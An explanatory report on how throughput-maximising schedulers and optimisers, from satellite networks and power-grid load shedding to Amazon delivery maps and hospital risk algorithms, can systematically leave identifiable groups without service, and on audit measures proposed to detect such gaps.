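The solar panels don't charge the battery in the Earth's shadow, and the transmitter uses power only when the satellite is sending data to the ground. The policy decides whether each satellite takes pictures, sends data, does both or does neither. The reward rises with each second of either activity and falls when a satellite drains its battery or overfills its memory.

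The policy earns the same reward for a second of photography whatever the target, and it receives no penalty if no satellite ever photographs a particular place. Stock and colleagues report only total rewards, so their results do not show whether any target went without pictures.

Simulated annealing is an older method that starts with a schedule, makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. With 50 or 100 satellites, it earned higher rewards than the learned policy. The learned policy had only 5 to 20 rounds of training, so this result is weak evidence about learned schedulers in general. But the same reward favours skipping an inconvenient target for any method that maximises it well, learned or not.

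### A failure zone in the Arctic

In *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 350 satellites on real orbits and trained a policy with a hand-designed reward. They reported by region how often handovers, which pass a connection from one satellite to the next, succeeded. Above 70 degrees north, the success rate fell as low as 55%. Preparing a handover takes 10 to 12 seconds when a satellite is low in the Arctic sky, and the reward did not account for this.

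This matches the claim that a policy can systematically deny service to an identifiable group without anyone intending it more closely than the other satellite simulations do. The failure was systematic, with success rates varying by less than two percentage points over ten training runs. It affected people in a region that an outsider could name in advance, and it resulted from an oversight. It is less clear whether it amounts to denial of service. If a user changes satellites every 8 minutes and 45% of handovers fail, the connection breaks about every 18 minutes, but Xu and colleagues do not report how long each break lasts.

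The cause also differs from the one in the two-user example, where serving one user took capacity from the other. The policy neglected Arctic users because its reward lacked a condition that mattered only in their region, and adding that condition solved most of the problem.

To find such conditions, Xu and colleagues have a language model read descriptions of the worst 5% of simulated runs and propose a rule. One such rule penalises the policy for starting a handover less than 10 seconds ahead when the satellite is less than 12 degrees above the horizon. The system replays the failed runs with the proposed rule and accepts the rule only if the success rate improves by at least 5% without breaking the latency limit. With such a rule, the success rate in the Arctic rose above 90%.

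The search for a rule begins only if someone has set a target for the region. Here the target was 85% success above 70 degrees north. Suppose 2% of all handovers take place there and 98% of the rest succeed. The worldwide success rate would be 97%, so a worldwide target of 85% would not trigger the search.

Xu and colleagues built both the flawed reward and the method that repaired it, so the 55% figure does not show how often engineers make this mistake. It is also uncertain how much the language model discovered, because the paper's example of the stored knowledge it can consult contains nearly the same rule about 12 seconds of preparation. The paper does not make clear whether this entry existed before the test.

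### What operators run, and a cut-off that someone ordered

Little is publicly known about the schedulers that commercial satellite operators use. Xie and colleagues state that Starlink uses beam hopping, but they tested their own scheduler only in simulation. The operators Eutelsat and Planet advised the ConstellAI project, which suggests some commercial interest, but Stock and colleagues do not report that either has adopted the software. Starlink's account of its latency work does not make clear whether any of its algorithms are learned. None of these sources shows that a commercial network runs a policy like the simulated ones.

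Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during the country's 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX disputed the report. If the report is correct, a person chose which area would lose service and staff carried out the order, so investigators could ask them what happened and why.

A scheduler that maximises throughput would drop cells when beams or power ran short and restore them when demand fell. It would also drop cells with weak signals on both sides of a front line. An ordered cut-off, by contrast, can follow a line on a map and continue until someone reverses it, even when the satellites overhead have spare capacity. Someone with terminals in several cells could check which pattern fits an outage better.

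This check might still be inconclusive. Jamming weakens signals near a front line, and fighting raises demand there, so an optimiser could cut off nearly the same cells as an order would. The operator could learn more by rerunning the scheduler on the recorded network state and seeing whether it drops the same cells.

### Why the cheapest power cut can keep hitting the same places

Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. If a large generator fails and the others cannot cover the demand, operators disconnect some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. This is called load shedding. An optimiser can plan it by minimising

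$$\sum_g f(P_g) + C \sum_i s_i$$

where $P_g$ is the output of generator $g$, $f$ is the cost of producing it, and $s_i$ is the amount of power cut at place $i$. The penalty $C$ is very large, so the optimiser mainly tries to keep the total cut small. It also has to respect the limits of the generators and power lines.

Power lines lose some of the electricity they carry, so supplying distant places usually takes more generation. Suppose that delivering 1 megawatt (MW) takes 1.05 MW of generation for a distant town and 1.01 MW for a nearby one. To close a gap of 78 MW, the operator has to cut 77.2 MW in the nearby town or 74.3 MW in the distant one. An optimiser that minimises the total cut therefore starts with the distant town. As the line to that town carries less power, its losses shrink, so later cuts may fall elsewhere. But the distances and lines will be much the same in the next emergency,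 so the distant town will probably be cut first again.

Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, tested this on a standard model grid with 14 nodes, 11 of them with customers. They doubled the usual demand to 518 MW and removed the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity. The cheapest plan cut power at only three of the 11 nodes with customers. One of the three, where the doubled demand was about 30 MW, lost almost all its power.

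To spread the cuts, Fang and colleagues limit a version of the Gini index. If $r_i$ is the share of demand that place $i$ loses, $\bar r$ is the average of these shares and $n$ is the number of places, the index is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i - r_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar r}$$

It equals 0 when every place loses the same share and 1 when a single place bears the whole cut. If three of eleven places lose equal shares and the rest lose nothing, it equals 0.8, which is close to the value for the cheapest plan.

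When Fang and colleagues required the index to be 0.05 or less, the cuts spread across the grid. The total cut grew by only 1.03 MW, and the cost rose by 1.27%. Spreading a cut of about 82 MW evenly leaves about 16% of each place's demand unmet. An operator might make such a cut by switching neighbourhoods off in turn.

A fair allocation loses far less here than in the two-user radio example, where it lost 45% of throughput, because the worst-hit node on this grid seems to take only slightly more generation to supply than the others. That slight difference still led the optimiser to cut almost all of the node's power to save about 1 MW overall.

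### Wildfire shut-offs in a model of Texas

Power lines can start wildfires, so utilities in some American states switch them off in dangerous weather. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2025) estimates which communities these shutoffs would affect in Texas, where utilities have not historically used them. The researchers simulated five days in June 2021 on a synthetic grid designed to resemble the state's, adding census and fire-risk data.

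The optimiser switched off the riskiest lines, then chose which medium-risk lines to switch off so that it cut as little power as possible in total while keeping the total fire risk below a limit. It used no demographic data. Before any investment in safer lines, Indigenous Texans lost 2.52% of the electricity they needed and Hispanic Texans 1.7%, compared with 1.22% for the whole population.

The model assigns the cuts at each node to groups in proportion to their share of the local population, so these differences depend entirely on where people live. Low-income Texans lost 0.92% and Black Texans 0.39%, both less than average, so the differences do not simply follow disadvantage. If demand is steady, a 2.52% loss over five days equals about three hours without power. But the cuts fell mainly on two areas in the north and west of the state, so some households would have lost far more and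 many others nothing.

Pollack and colleagues then gave the optimiser a budget of $1 billion to bury power lines, which removes their fire risk. At $7 million a mile, this pays for about 143 miles. They compared several ways of choosing which lines to bury. The table shows the percentage of each group's demand that went unmet.

| How the optimiser chose the lines | Everyone | Indigenous | Hispanic | White |
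| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lines buried | 1.22 | 2.52 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Smallest total cut | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Same, with 40% of the money for areas flagged by CEJST | 0.35 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Same, with 40% of the improvement for areas flagged by CEJST | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Same, with 40% of the money for areas flagged by SVI | 0.37 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Same, with 40% of the improvement for areas flagged by SVI | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
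| Smallest cut for the worst-hit group | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Same, with 40% of the improvement for areas flagged by SVI | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Minimising the total amount of electricity cut reduced every group's losses, but it left Indigenous Texans relatively worse off, with losses almost three times the average instead of about twice. The optimiser buries lines where each dollar prevents the largest loss of electricity. In one of the two hard-hit areas, where the Indigenous share of the population is relatively high, many lines would cost more than $100 million each to bury.

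The 40% rules follow Justice40, a Biden administration policy that aimed to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. Two government indices, the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool (CEJST) and the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), determine which census tracts (small areas used for the census) count as disadvantaged. Three of the four rules left Indigenous Texans with larger cuts than they had without a rule. The fourth lowered their losses only from 0.97% to 0.88%.

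Pollack and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is a "curse of aggregation", in which an index combines everyone in a tract into a single profile. Even the tracts with the highest Indigenous shares are less than 5% Indigenous, so other residents largely determine how the index classifies the tract. The SVI flags about 38% of all Texas tracts but only 28% of those that lose power in the model. A random selection of the same number of tracts would have included more of those that lose power. The CEJST does slightly better, flagging 40% of all tracts and 37% of those that lose power.

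The researchers also adapted the CEJST to consider only wildfire risk within Texas, but it still missed the hard-hit areas. An index based on local conditions can also miss the effects of the wider network. A tract with little fire risk of its own can lose power because the line that supplies it crosses fire-prone land far away.

The last two plans in the table protect groups directly, by minimising the largest percentage loss in any group. On its own, this lowered Indigenous losses to 0.75% but raised the overall loss from 0.33% to 0.49%. Adding one of the SVI rules gave the same 0.75% with an overall loss of 0.45%, so part of the increase was avoidable. An objective that counts only the worst-hit group does not prevent unnecessary cuts to the others. Pollack and colleagues reduced these cuts by recalculating the power flows afterwards, but they kept the original choice of lines.

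Under the plan with the smaller extra loss, Texans as a whole lose roughly 50 more megawatt-hours for every one that Indigenous people are spared, because Indigenous people make up less than 1% of the state's population. On the 14-node grid, a fairer outcome required only a slightly larger total cut, distributed differently. In Texas, it requires spending a limited budget on some of the most expensive lines. Pollack and colleagues say policymakers should decide how much extra loss is acceptable.

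The researchers chose their five days because demand and fire risk were both relatively high, and Fang and colleagues similarly doubled demand to strain their grid. These models show who would lose power under such conditions and how a different objective would shift the cuts, but not how often the conditions arise or how often a utility would carry out the cheapest plan unchanged.

### Planning fairer cuts in milliseconds

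Operators may have only milliseconds or seconds to shed load after a failure, which can be too little time to solve a large optimisation problem. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to speed up the calculation. Most of the problem's limits do not affect the answer in a given emergency. For example, if a line is running at half its capacity, lowering its limit slightly would not change the plan. The neural network predicts from current demand which limits will matter, and the computer then ignores the others and solves a set of linear equations, which is much quicker. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on model grids with 3 and 73 nodes and report that it works in milliseconds.

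People still write the objective and the fairness limits. Zhou and colleagues propose three kinds of limit, where $s_i$ is the share of its demand that place $i$ loses:

- No place may lose more than $\gamma$ times the average share. If $\gamma = 2$ and places lose 10% on average, none may lose more than 20%.
- The shares lost by places $i$ and $j$ may differ by no more than a set amount, $\delta_{ij}$.
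- For each social characteristic, such as age or income, every place has a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1. The total $\sum_i s_i v_i$ must not exceed a limit, $\epsilon$.

A strict third limit steers cuts away from places with high scores, because neither $s_i$ nor $v_i$ can be negative. Zhou and colleagues intend the limit to make the cuts independent of each characteristic. Instead, it protects places with many old people if the score measures the share of elderly residents, and rich places at the expense of poor ones if the score measures income. Even a plan that cuts the same share everywhere can violate the limit if the shortage is large enough.

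If the neural network wrongly predicts that a limit will not matter, the computer leaves it out, and the resulting plan may violate it. The missing limit could be the one that keeps a distant town from losing all its power. An operator could check each plan against the full list of limits before using it, which takes far less time than solving the whole problem, but would need another plan ready in case the first one fails.

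## Evidence from systems in use

Models can show who would lose service under a given objective, but not who has lost it. Journalists, researchers and hospital staff have documented five cases in enough detail to examine what the operator optimised, whether the rule was learned in training, who lost service, whether anyone intended it and how it was discovered. None involves software that reallocated a resource between users in real time. Only two involve a learned rule, and one of those never went into use.

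### Same-day delivery in Boston and elsewhere

In April 2016, Bloomberg compared a map of Amazon's same-day delivery areas with data on residents' race. In six large cities, the service excluded predominantly Black zip codes to varying degrees. Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with same-day delivery, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). In Boston, the only three zip codes without the service were in the mostly Black neighbourhood of Roxbury. Areas with the service completely surrounded them (WBUR, *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms*, 2016).

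Amazon denied using race. GeekWire reported that, according to Amazon's spokesman, the company looked first for zip codes with many members of Prime, its paid subscription scheme. Driving distance to the nearest warehouse also counted, according to The Map Room's *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery*. HardOCP News, in *Should Amazon Consider The Race Of Its Customers?*, reposted a passage in which the spokesman says the company's goal is "to serve as many people as we can".

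That goal favours places where each delivery is cheap. Brueck (2016) explained that Amazon used its own drivers and local couriers because same-day parcels could not go through the postal service. But distance from the warehouse can't easily explain why Roxbury was excluded, because drivers were already serving every neighbourhood around it. A shortage of Prime members might explain it, but outsiders could not check because Amazon did not disclose its membership figures.

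The rule could also have perpetuated itself. A Prime member in Roxbury paid the same $99 a year as one in the next neighbourhood but got less for it, so residents there had less reason to join. Low membership would then have helped to keep the area off the delivery map.

Roxbury's members lacked same-day delivery but could still order from Amazon and wait longer. Whether anyone intended this exclusion depends partly on how intent is defined. Nothing suggests that Amazon set out to exclude Black customers, but the company drew up its maps in advance, and anyone who looked at the one for Boston could have seen that Roxbury was left out. Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) argued that the cause did not really matter as long as the effect continued.

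A week after the Bloomberg article, Amazon confirmed that it would extend the service to Roxbury, according to WBUR. The Map Room reported similar announcements for other excluded areas. The speed of the change suggests that the extra cost was never a serious obstacle.

### Distance from a data centre

Amazon's cloud-computing business also has to choose which places to serve well. In 2019 it began opening small data centres, called Local Zones, to give people in large cities faster responses. Martin and Dogar (2023), in *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters*, count 27 of them and measure how such sites affect latency, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of devices that time internet connections.

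The table compares the time to reach the cloud companies' large data centres in 2019 with the time to reach the edge of three companies' private networks in 2022. Martin and Dogar use the 2022 times to predict latency once the companies have small data centres at those edges. All times are in milliseconds.

| Continent | Median, large centres | Median, network edge | 80th percentile, large centres | 80th percentile, network edge |
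| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 12.3 | 10.6 | 22.8 | 18.5 |
| Europe | 13.3 | 7.9 | 24.6 | 14.5 |
| Oceania | 16.8 | 8.8 | 36.7 | 17.3 |
| Asia | 16.5 | 8.1 | 87.5 | 40.1 |
| South America | 41.6 | 11.6 | 88.7 | 31.7 |
| Africa | 47.5 | 15.1 | 190.0 | 44.3 |

Every continent benefits, and Africa's 80th percentile drops from more than eight times North America's to about 2.4 times. But the devices are not distributed like the population, so Martin and Dogar also calculated how far people live from a data centre.

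Within the United States, a person at the 90th percentile of distance from Amazon's large centres was 9.1 times as far from one as a person at the 10th percentile. Including Local Zones raised the ratio to 23.1. The ratio can rise even when everyone ends up closer to a site. If new sites bring the nearest tenth of people from 40 kilometres to 10 and the furthest tenth from 400 to 250, the ratio rises from 10 to 25.

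Access became more equal across income groups. Martin and Dogar counted the data centres within 70 kilometres of each census tract and calculated a concentration index, which is 0 when everyone has equal access and 1 when only the richest have any. The index fell from 0.50 to 0.22 once they included Local Zones. Worldwide, where they used night-time lights to estimate wealth, it peaked at 0.77 after the first Local Zone opened and had fallen to 0.70 by the time of the study.

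Amazon could have spread access more fairly, without reaching fewer people, by placing sites in El Paso, Detroit, Memphis and Tampa. Each had more people within 70 kilometres than some of the cities it chose. Satellite internet may also narrow the gap. The lowest latency from each of 42 Starlink connections to the edge of Amazon's network varied by only 10 milliseconds, but all 42 were in North America, Europe or Oceania.

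Of the five cases, this one has the objective closest to that of the satellite scenario. A company chose sites over several years, and no users lost service, though those far from every site reached the cloud more slowly.

### Two algorithms for giving patients extra help

Length of stay, the time from admission to discharge, is a hospital's equivalent of latency. At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began training a model to shorten it, using three years of patient records, according to an article reposted by The Living Library. The model would predict which patients could leave soonest, and the hospital would assign them case managers to remove anything that might delay their discharge.

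In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a professor of health-care ethics there, describes an algorithm for predicting how long the hospital's patients would stay. Adding patients' zip codes to the clinical data made the predictions more accurate, but also tied them to race and income, because patients from poor or predominantly African-American neighbourhoods were more likely to stay longer. Since case managers were to be assigned to patients expected to leave sooner, the hospital would have sent them mainly to white, educated and affluent patients.

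This is close to serving the shortest jobs first, with case managers in place of servers. It might not even have achieved the hospital's aim, because the model predicted how long patients would stay, not how much a case manager could shorten the stay. If a case manager can save half a day for a patient who is nearly ready to leave and two days for a patient who has nowhere safe to go, helping the second frees more beds.

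The hospital's own analysts noticed the problem before any patient missed out. Chin says they were "horrified", took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, and later championed formal checks on new algorithms. He and data scientists from Google then used the case in an article on fairness in machine learning, published in December 2018 according to the University of Chicago's *Marshall Chin to Length of Stay* page. Chin gives no figures for how many patients the model would have affected. He suspects similar things are happening in many other places "under the radar".

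The second algorithm was already in wide use when researchers examined it. It scored patients to help American health systems decide who got a place in programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the algorithm predicted health-care costs rather than illness.

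At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm predicted costs, its proxy objective, about equally well for both groups, but its scores understated Black patients' health needs relative to those of white patients.

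Spending did not match illness because the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one. Black patients in the sample cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients. But they also had more active illnesses, an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2, so spending per illness was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

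Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated who would qualify without this gap, measuring need by the number of chronic illnesses. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until no such swap was possible. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is therefore an estimate, not a result observed after a correction.

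Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so they seemed to be getting more than their share. A check by race alone could therefore have missed the disparity, which appears only when the comparison accounts for illness.

The bias seems to have been unintentional. Sicker patients usually cost more, and the researchers call the designers' choice of cost as the target reasonable in some respects. They took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on national data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined costs with chronic illnesses. This change removed more than 80% of the bias by one measure.

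Other health systems have since looked for the problem themselves. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at UC Davis Health in California that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. This Week Health's *UC Davis Health Unveils AI Model to Improve Care and Equity* reported that after a year in use the model was underestimating the risk for African American and Hispanic patients, so the health system adjusted it. Unlike the older algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong thing, the UC Davis model predicted the right outcomes but did so inaccurately for some groups.

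In the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients lost places on a programme that might have helped them. They kept their ordinary care, and a doctor could still recommend a place for many of those below the cut-off.

### Who lost power in Texas

The most serious loss of service came during the winter storm of February 2021. Power stations failed in the cold, and at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand. By 7 p.m. it had ordered cuts totalling 20,000 MW, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a staff report by the federal energy regulator, FERC. The cuts lasted almost three days. More than four million customers were without power at the peak, and an estimated 250 people died in the storm.

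ERCOT decided how much power to cut, and the local utilities decided where. The utilities did not use an optimiser like the ones in the load-shedding models. Their plans aimed to spare circuits that supplied critical facilities such as hospitals and emergency call centres. Usually they would then have rotated the outages, switching one group of neighbourhoods back on as they switched off the next.

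The size of the order made it hard to rotate the outages. At the worst point, utilities had to cut 28% of the state's peak load. They also had to leave at least another 25% connected, as a reserve that equipment could disconnect automatically if the grid began to fail. That left 47% of peak load, including all the critical circuits. If, for example, the critical circuits carried 30%, only 17% would have been available to switch off in turn, too little to replace the 28% already cut. FERC found that utilities had to draw on some of the circuits in the automatic reserve.

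During the Texas blackouts, a household's chance of keeping its power depended partly on whether it shared a circuit with a critical facility. *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) quotes the energy consultant Alison Silverstein: "You're protecting noncritical customers who are essentially freeloading." She added that circuits without a critical facility tend to serve more low-income residents.

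Austin's utility spared downtown from outages because a medical centre, a COVID-19 care site and City Hall were there, according to Skibell and Lee's *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, published by E&E News. On the morning of 16 February, 8% of customers in the downtown zip code had no power, compared with 62% and 77% in two zip codes in neighbouring East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. But in some wealthy suburbs, between 89% and 100% of customers had no power, and Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the utility's whole area.

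Utilities could protect only the facilities they knew to be critical. FERC found that most of the natural gas producers and processors it surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical facilities. Cutting their power helped reduce the supply of gas to power stations already short of it. The size of this effect is unknown, and 60% of the generating units with gas supply problems had problems before the cuts began.

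The day after the first power cuts, Dobbins and Tabuchi (2021) reported in *Texas Blackouts Hit Minority Neighborhoods Especially Hard* that experts believed marginalised communities had been among the first to lose power. To work out who lost power across the state, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night, because utility records are mostly confidential or cover whole counties. They compared the brightness of each 450-metre square on the storm nights with its usual brightness and counted a large enough drop as an outage. Voltage sensors in Houston showed that 89% of the areas they flagged had lost power, and that the method detected 73% of all the areas that did.

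In the areas with the highest share of minority residents, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. The first version of the work found a larger gap. NCDP's *Disaster Response and Equity* gives the early figures as 47% and 10% to 11%, and UMass Amherst's *Frozen Out* summarised the difference as four times as many outages.

Low income does not explain the disparity. Between 22% and 24% of people were without power at every income level, and in a statistical model that included both race and income, wealthier areas with many minority residents had the highest risk. Sharing a circuit with a hospital also explains little of the disparity. Areas with at least one critical facility had 16% lower odds of an outage, a difference that Shah and colleagues consider too small to account for it.

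When Shah and colleagues controlled for county, their estimate of the effect of race changed substantially, and they saw no clear pattern within Harris County, the state's most populous. Satellite images also can't distinguish a circuit that a utility switched off from a power line that failed in the ice. The researchers therefore make no claim about the cause.

The utilities switched off circuits deliberately, but nobody has shown that they meant to cut off minority neighbourhoods. The head of Oncor, which supplies Dallas, told legislators that he had ordered his staff to be even-handed. In Austin, council member Natasha Harper-Madison traced East Austin's lack of critical facilities to segregation, which the council had formalised in 1928 by creating a "Negro District". The utility's rule mentioned only critical facilities, but earlier officials had helped decide where those facilities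 would be, partly on the basis of race, so the outcome was not simply an accident.

Texas's utility regulator said in 2021 that it was investigating who had lost power and why. The final federal report made 28 recommendations, including improving utilities' ability to rotate outages, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

### How far the cases support the claim

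None of the five cases clearly shows a policy that systematically denies service to an identifiable group without anyone intending it. The care-management algorithm comes closest, because it was learned, it consistently disadvantaged sick Black patients, and its designers apparently didn't mean it to. But those patients lost extra help, not basic care, and the algorithm did not allocate a live resource. In Texas, people lost a basic service, but operators cut it off on purpose, and the reason for the racial pattern is unknown.

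Finding no cases counts more strongly against the claim if a real case would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such cut-offs happen. If they do happen, and there is a 90% chance that at least one would have come to light by now, finding none should lower that person's estimate to 9%. If the chance of one coming to light were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

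The five cases suggest that the chance is low. Bloomberg could examine Amazon's delivery areas because they stayed the same long enough to map. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, the data behind them and the patients' later records, which they describe as a rare opportunity. They write that outsiders without an algorithm's objective and training data "can only guess" at the cause of a disparity. The utilities serving San Antonio and Houston refused to say which neighbourhoods had lost power. A scheduler that reallocates bandwidth every few milliseconds has no fixed service areas for a journalist to map, and its operator may not publish its objective or its service by area.

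Residents would complain if their whole town were cut off for a long time, so the lack of a known case is better evidence against large, lasting exclusions than against brief or scattered ones. But complaints do not reveal the cause of an outage. Texans knew within hours that the power was out, yet two years later researchers with satellite data still could not say why some communities had lost it more often than others.

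The table gives the answers for each case.

| Case | What the operator optimised | Learned rule? | Who lost what | Intended? | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon same-day delivery | Number of Prime members reached, taking account of driving distance | No sign of one | Residents of many mostly Black zip codes went without same-day delivery | Amazon denied any role for race but drew the maps | Bloomberg compared delivery areas with residents' race |
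| Amazon data centres | Latency in large cities | No sign of one | Nobody lost service, but the relative gap in distance grew | Amazon chose the sites; no sign that it wanted a wider gap | Researchers measured latency and distance |
| University of Chicago length-of-stay model | Shorter hospital stays | Yes | Nobody, but patients from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods would have missed extra help | No | The hospital's own analysts noticed |
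| Care-management algorithm | Accurate prediction of health-care costs | Yes | Sick Black patients lost places on a care programme | No sign of it | Researchers had the algorithm's scores and patients' records |
| Texas power cuts | Keeping the grid running and critical facilities supplied | No | Over four million customers lost power, with higher rates in areas with many minority residents | The cuts were deliberate; no evidence that the racial pattern was | News reports, one utility's data and satellite images |

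## Why ordinary tests miss the effect, and tests proposed to catch it

Journalists, researchers and hospital staff found the patterns in those cases by comparing groups or places. An operator's usual performance figures combine all users, so a group can lose service without the figures getting noticeably worse.

### A missing region and a good average

Suppose a network receives 10 million requests a day and aims to answer 99.5% of them. One region sends 0.4% of the requests, or 40,000 a day, and the routing software answers none of them. If every other request succeeds, availability is

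$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 - 40{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 99.6\%$$

The network meets its target, so no alarm goes off, however long this lasts. If the residents lose patience and send only 10,000 requests a day, measured availability rises to 99.9%. A tighter target only reduces the size of the region that can lose service unnoticed.

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance separately for each group or place instead of as one average. If the operator splits the same log by region, one region shows 0% and the others show 100%.

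Small regions make such reports noisy. A region with 100 requests a day misses a 99.5% success target after a single failure. If each request has a 0.4% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, this happens about one day in three, and an operator with 1,000 such regions would get about 330 false alarms a day. A cut-off is much easier to recognise because nearly every request fails. An alarm that required nearly every request to fail for an hour would rarely go off by chance, although a storm could still trigger it.

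The operator also has to choose the right groups. Suppose two regions each have 100 users with old terminals and 100 with new ones. In the north, 60 of the users with old terminals and all of those with new ones get service. In the south, all of the users with old terminals and 60 of those with new ones get service. Service then reaches 80% of users in each region and 80% of users with each type of terminal, so comparing regions or terminal types separately shows no problem.

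Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, proposes a measure that covers such combinations. If $f_s$ is the share of group $s$ with some outcome and $f$ is the share of everyone with it, the measure is

$$b_s = 1 - \frac{f_s}{f}$$

For northern users with old terminals, the measure is $1 - 0.6/0.8$, or 0.25, so they get service 25% less often than users overall. In a standard census dataset, Scarone finds a value of 0.70 for high incomes among non-white women. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 regions, five types of terminal and four price plans, there are 2,000 to check, many with few users.

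### Measuring the gap between two groups' waits

A scheduler can also make one group wait longer without refusing its requests. Mahdizadeh Shahri, who found longer delays for women's searches, proposes measuring such gaps with the earth mover's distance. Let $F_A(x)$ be the share of group A's requests that finish within $x$ milliseconds, and $F_B(x)$ the same share for group B. The distance is

$$D = \left(\int \left|F_A(x) - F_B(x)\right|^p dx\right)^{1/p}$$

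When $p = 1$, this is the area between the two curves. The name comes from imagining each group's waiting times as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose A's four requests take 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds, and B's take 10, 20, 30 and 120. To make the two distributions match, a quarter of B's has to move 80 milliseconds, so the distance is 0.25 times 80, or 20 milliseconds. The area between the curves is also 20, because between 40 and 120 milliseconds all of A's requests have finished but only three quarters of B's have.

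The distance would also be 20 milliseconds if each of B's requests took 20 milliseconds longer than A's, so it doesn't distinguish a small delay for everyone from a large delay for a few. Raising $p$ gives extra weight to delays that affect a large share of requests, which makes a long delay for a few count for less. At $p = 2$, the formula gives about 3.0 for the shared delay and 2.2 for the single long one.

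A gap in the slowest requests can almost disappear for the same reason. If 2% of women's searches took 41 milliseconds longer than men's and the rest took the same time, the distance would be only 0.8 milliseconds.

Refused requests can also distort the distance. If the service refuses B's 120-millisecond request and leaves it out of the log, the distance falls from 20 milliseconds to 5, and B looks like the faster group. Recording the refusal as ten seconds would raise the distance to 2,490 milliseconds. The distance also does not show which group is slower, so an audit has to report that separately.

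Mahdizadeh Shahri reports the slowest response times in the search experiment but no distances, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measure works or what value should trigger an alarm. A planned system, Bias-Controller, would monitor response times and reprioritise requests to reduce the gap while still meeting latency targets.

### When operators do not know who their users are

An operator can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to each. A satellite operator knows roughly where its terminals are, because it has to point beams at them, so it can check directly whether a region has lost service. It is less likely to know its customers' language, income or ethnicity. It can use their district as a stand-in, but mixed districts make the comparison less accurate.

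Suppose one group loses service 10% of the time and another 60% of the time. In a district where 70% of residents belong to the second group, the overall rate is 45%. In a district where 10% do, it is 15%. An audit comparing the districts would find a threefold difference, although the difference between the groups is sixfold. If both districts were split evenly between the groups, each would have a rate of 35% and the audit would find no difference.

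Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tested stand-in groups as a way to correct a system rather than audit it. They took trained classifiers, such as one that decides whether to recommend a business, and added a fixed amount to the score of every member of each stand-in group, choosing the amounts so that the classifier selected the right share of each group. They then checked whether this also made the classifier fairer to the real groups on new data.

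The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of each real group that the classifier selected and the share it should have selected.

| Real groups | Stand-in groups | No correction | Corrected with stand-ins | Corrected with real groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, medium and large businesses | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 500 providers | 100 size bands | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
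| Race | Gender | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Gender | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| 24 languages | 35 countries | 24.02 | 25.25 | 25.31 |
| 35 countries | 24 languages | 21.85 | 23.86 | 24.14 |

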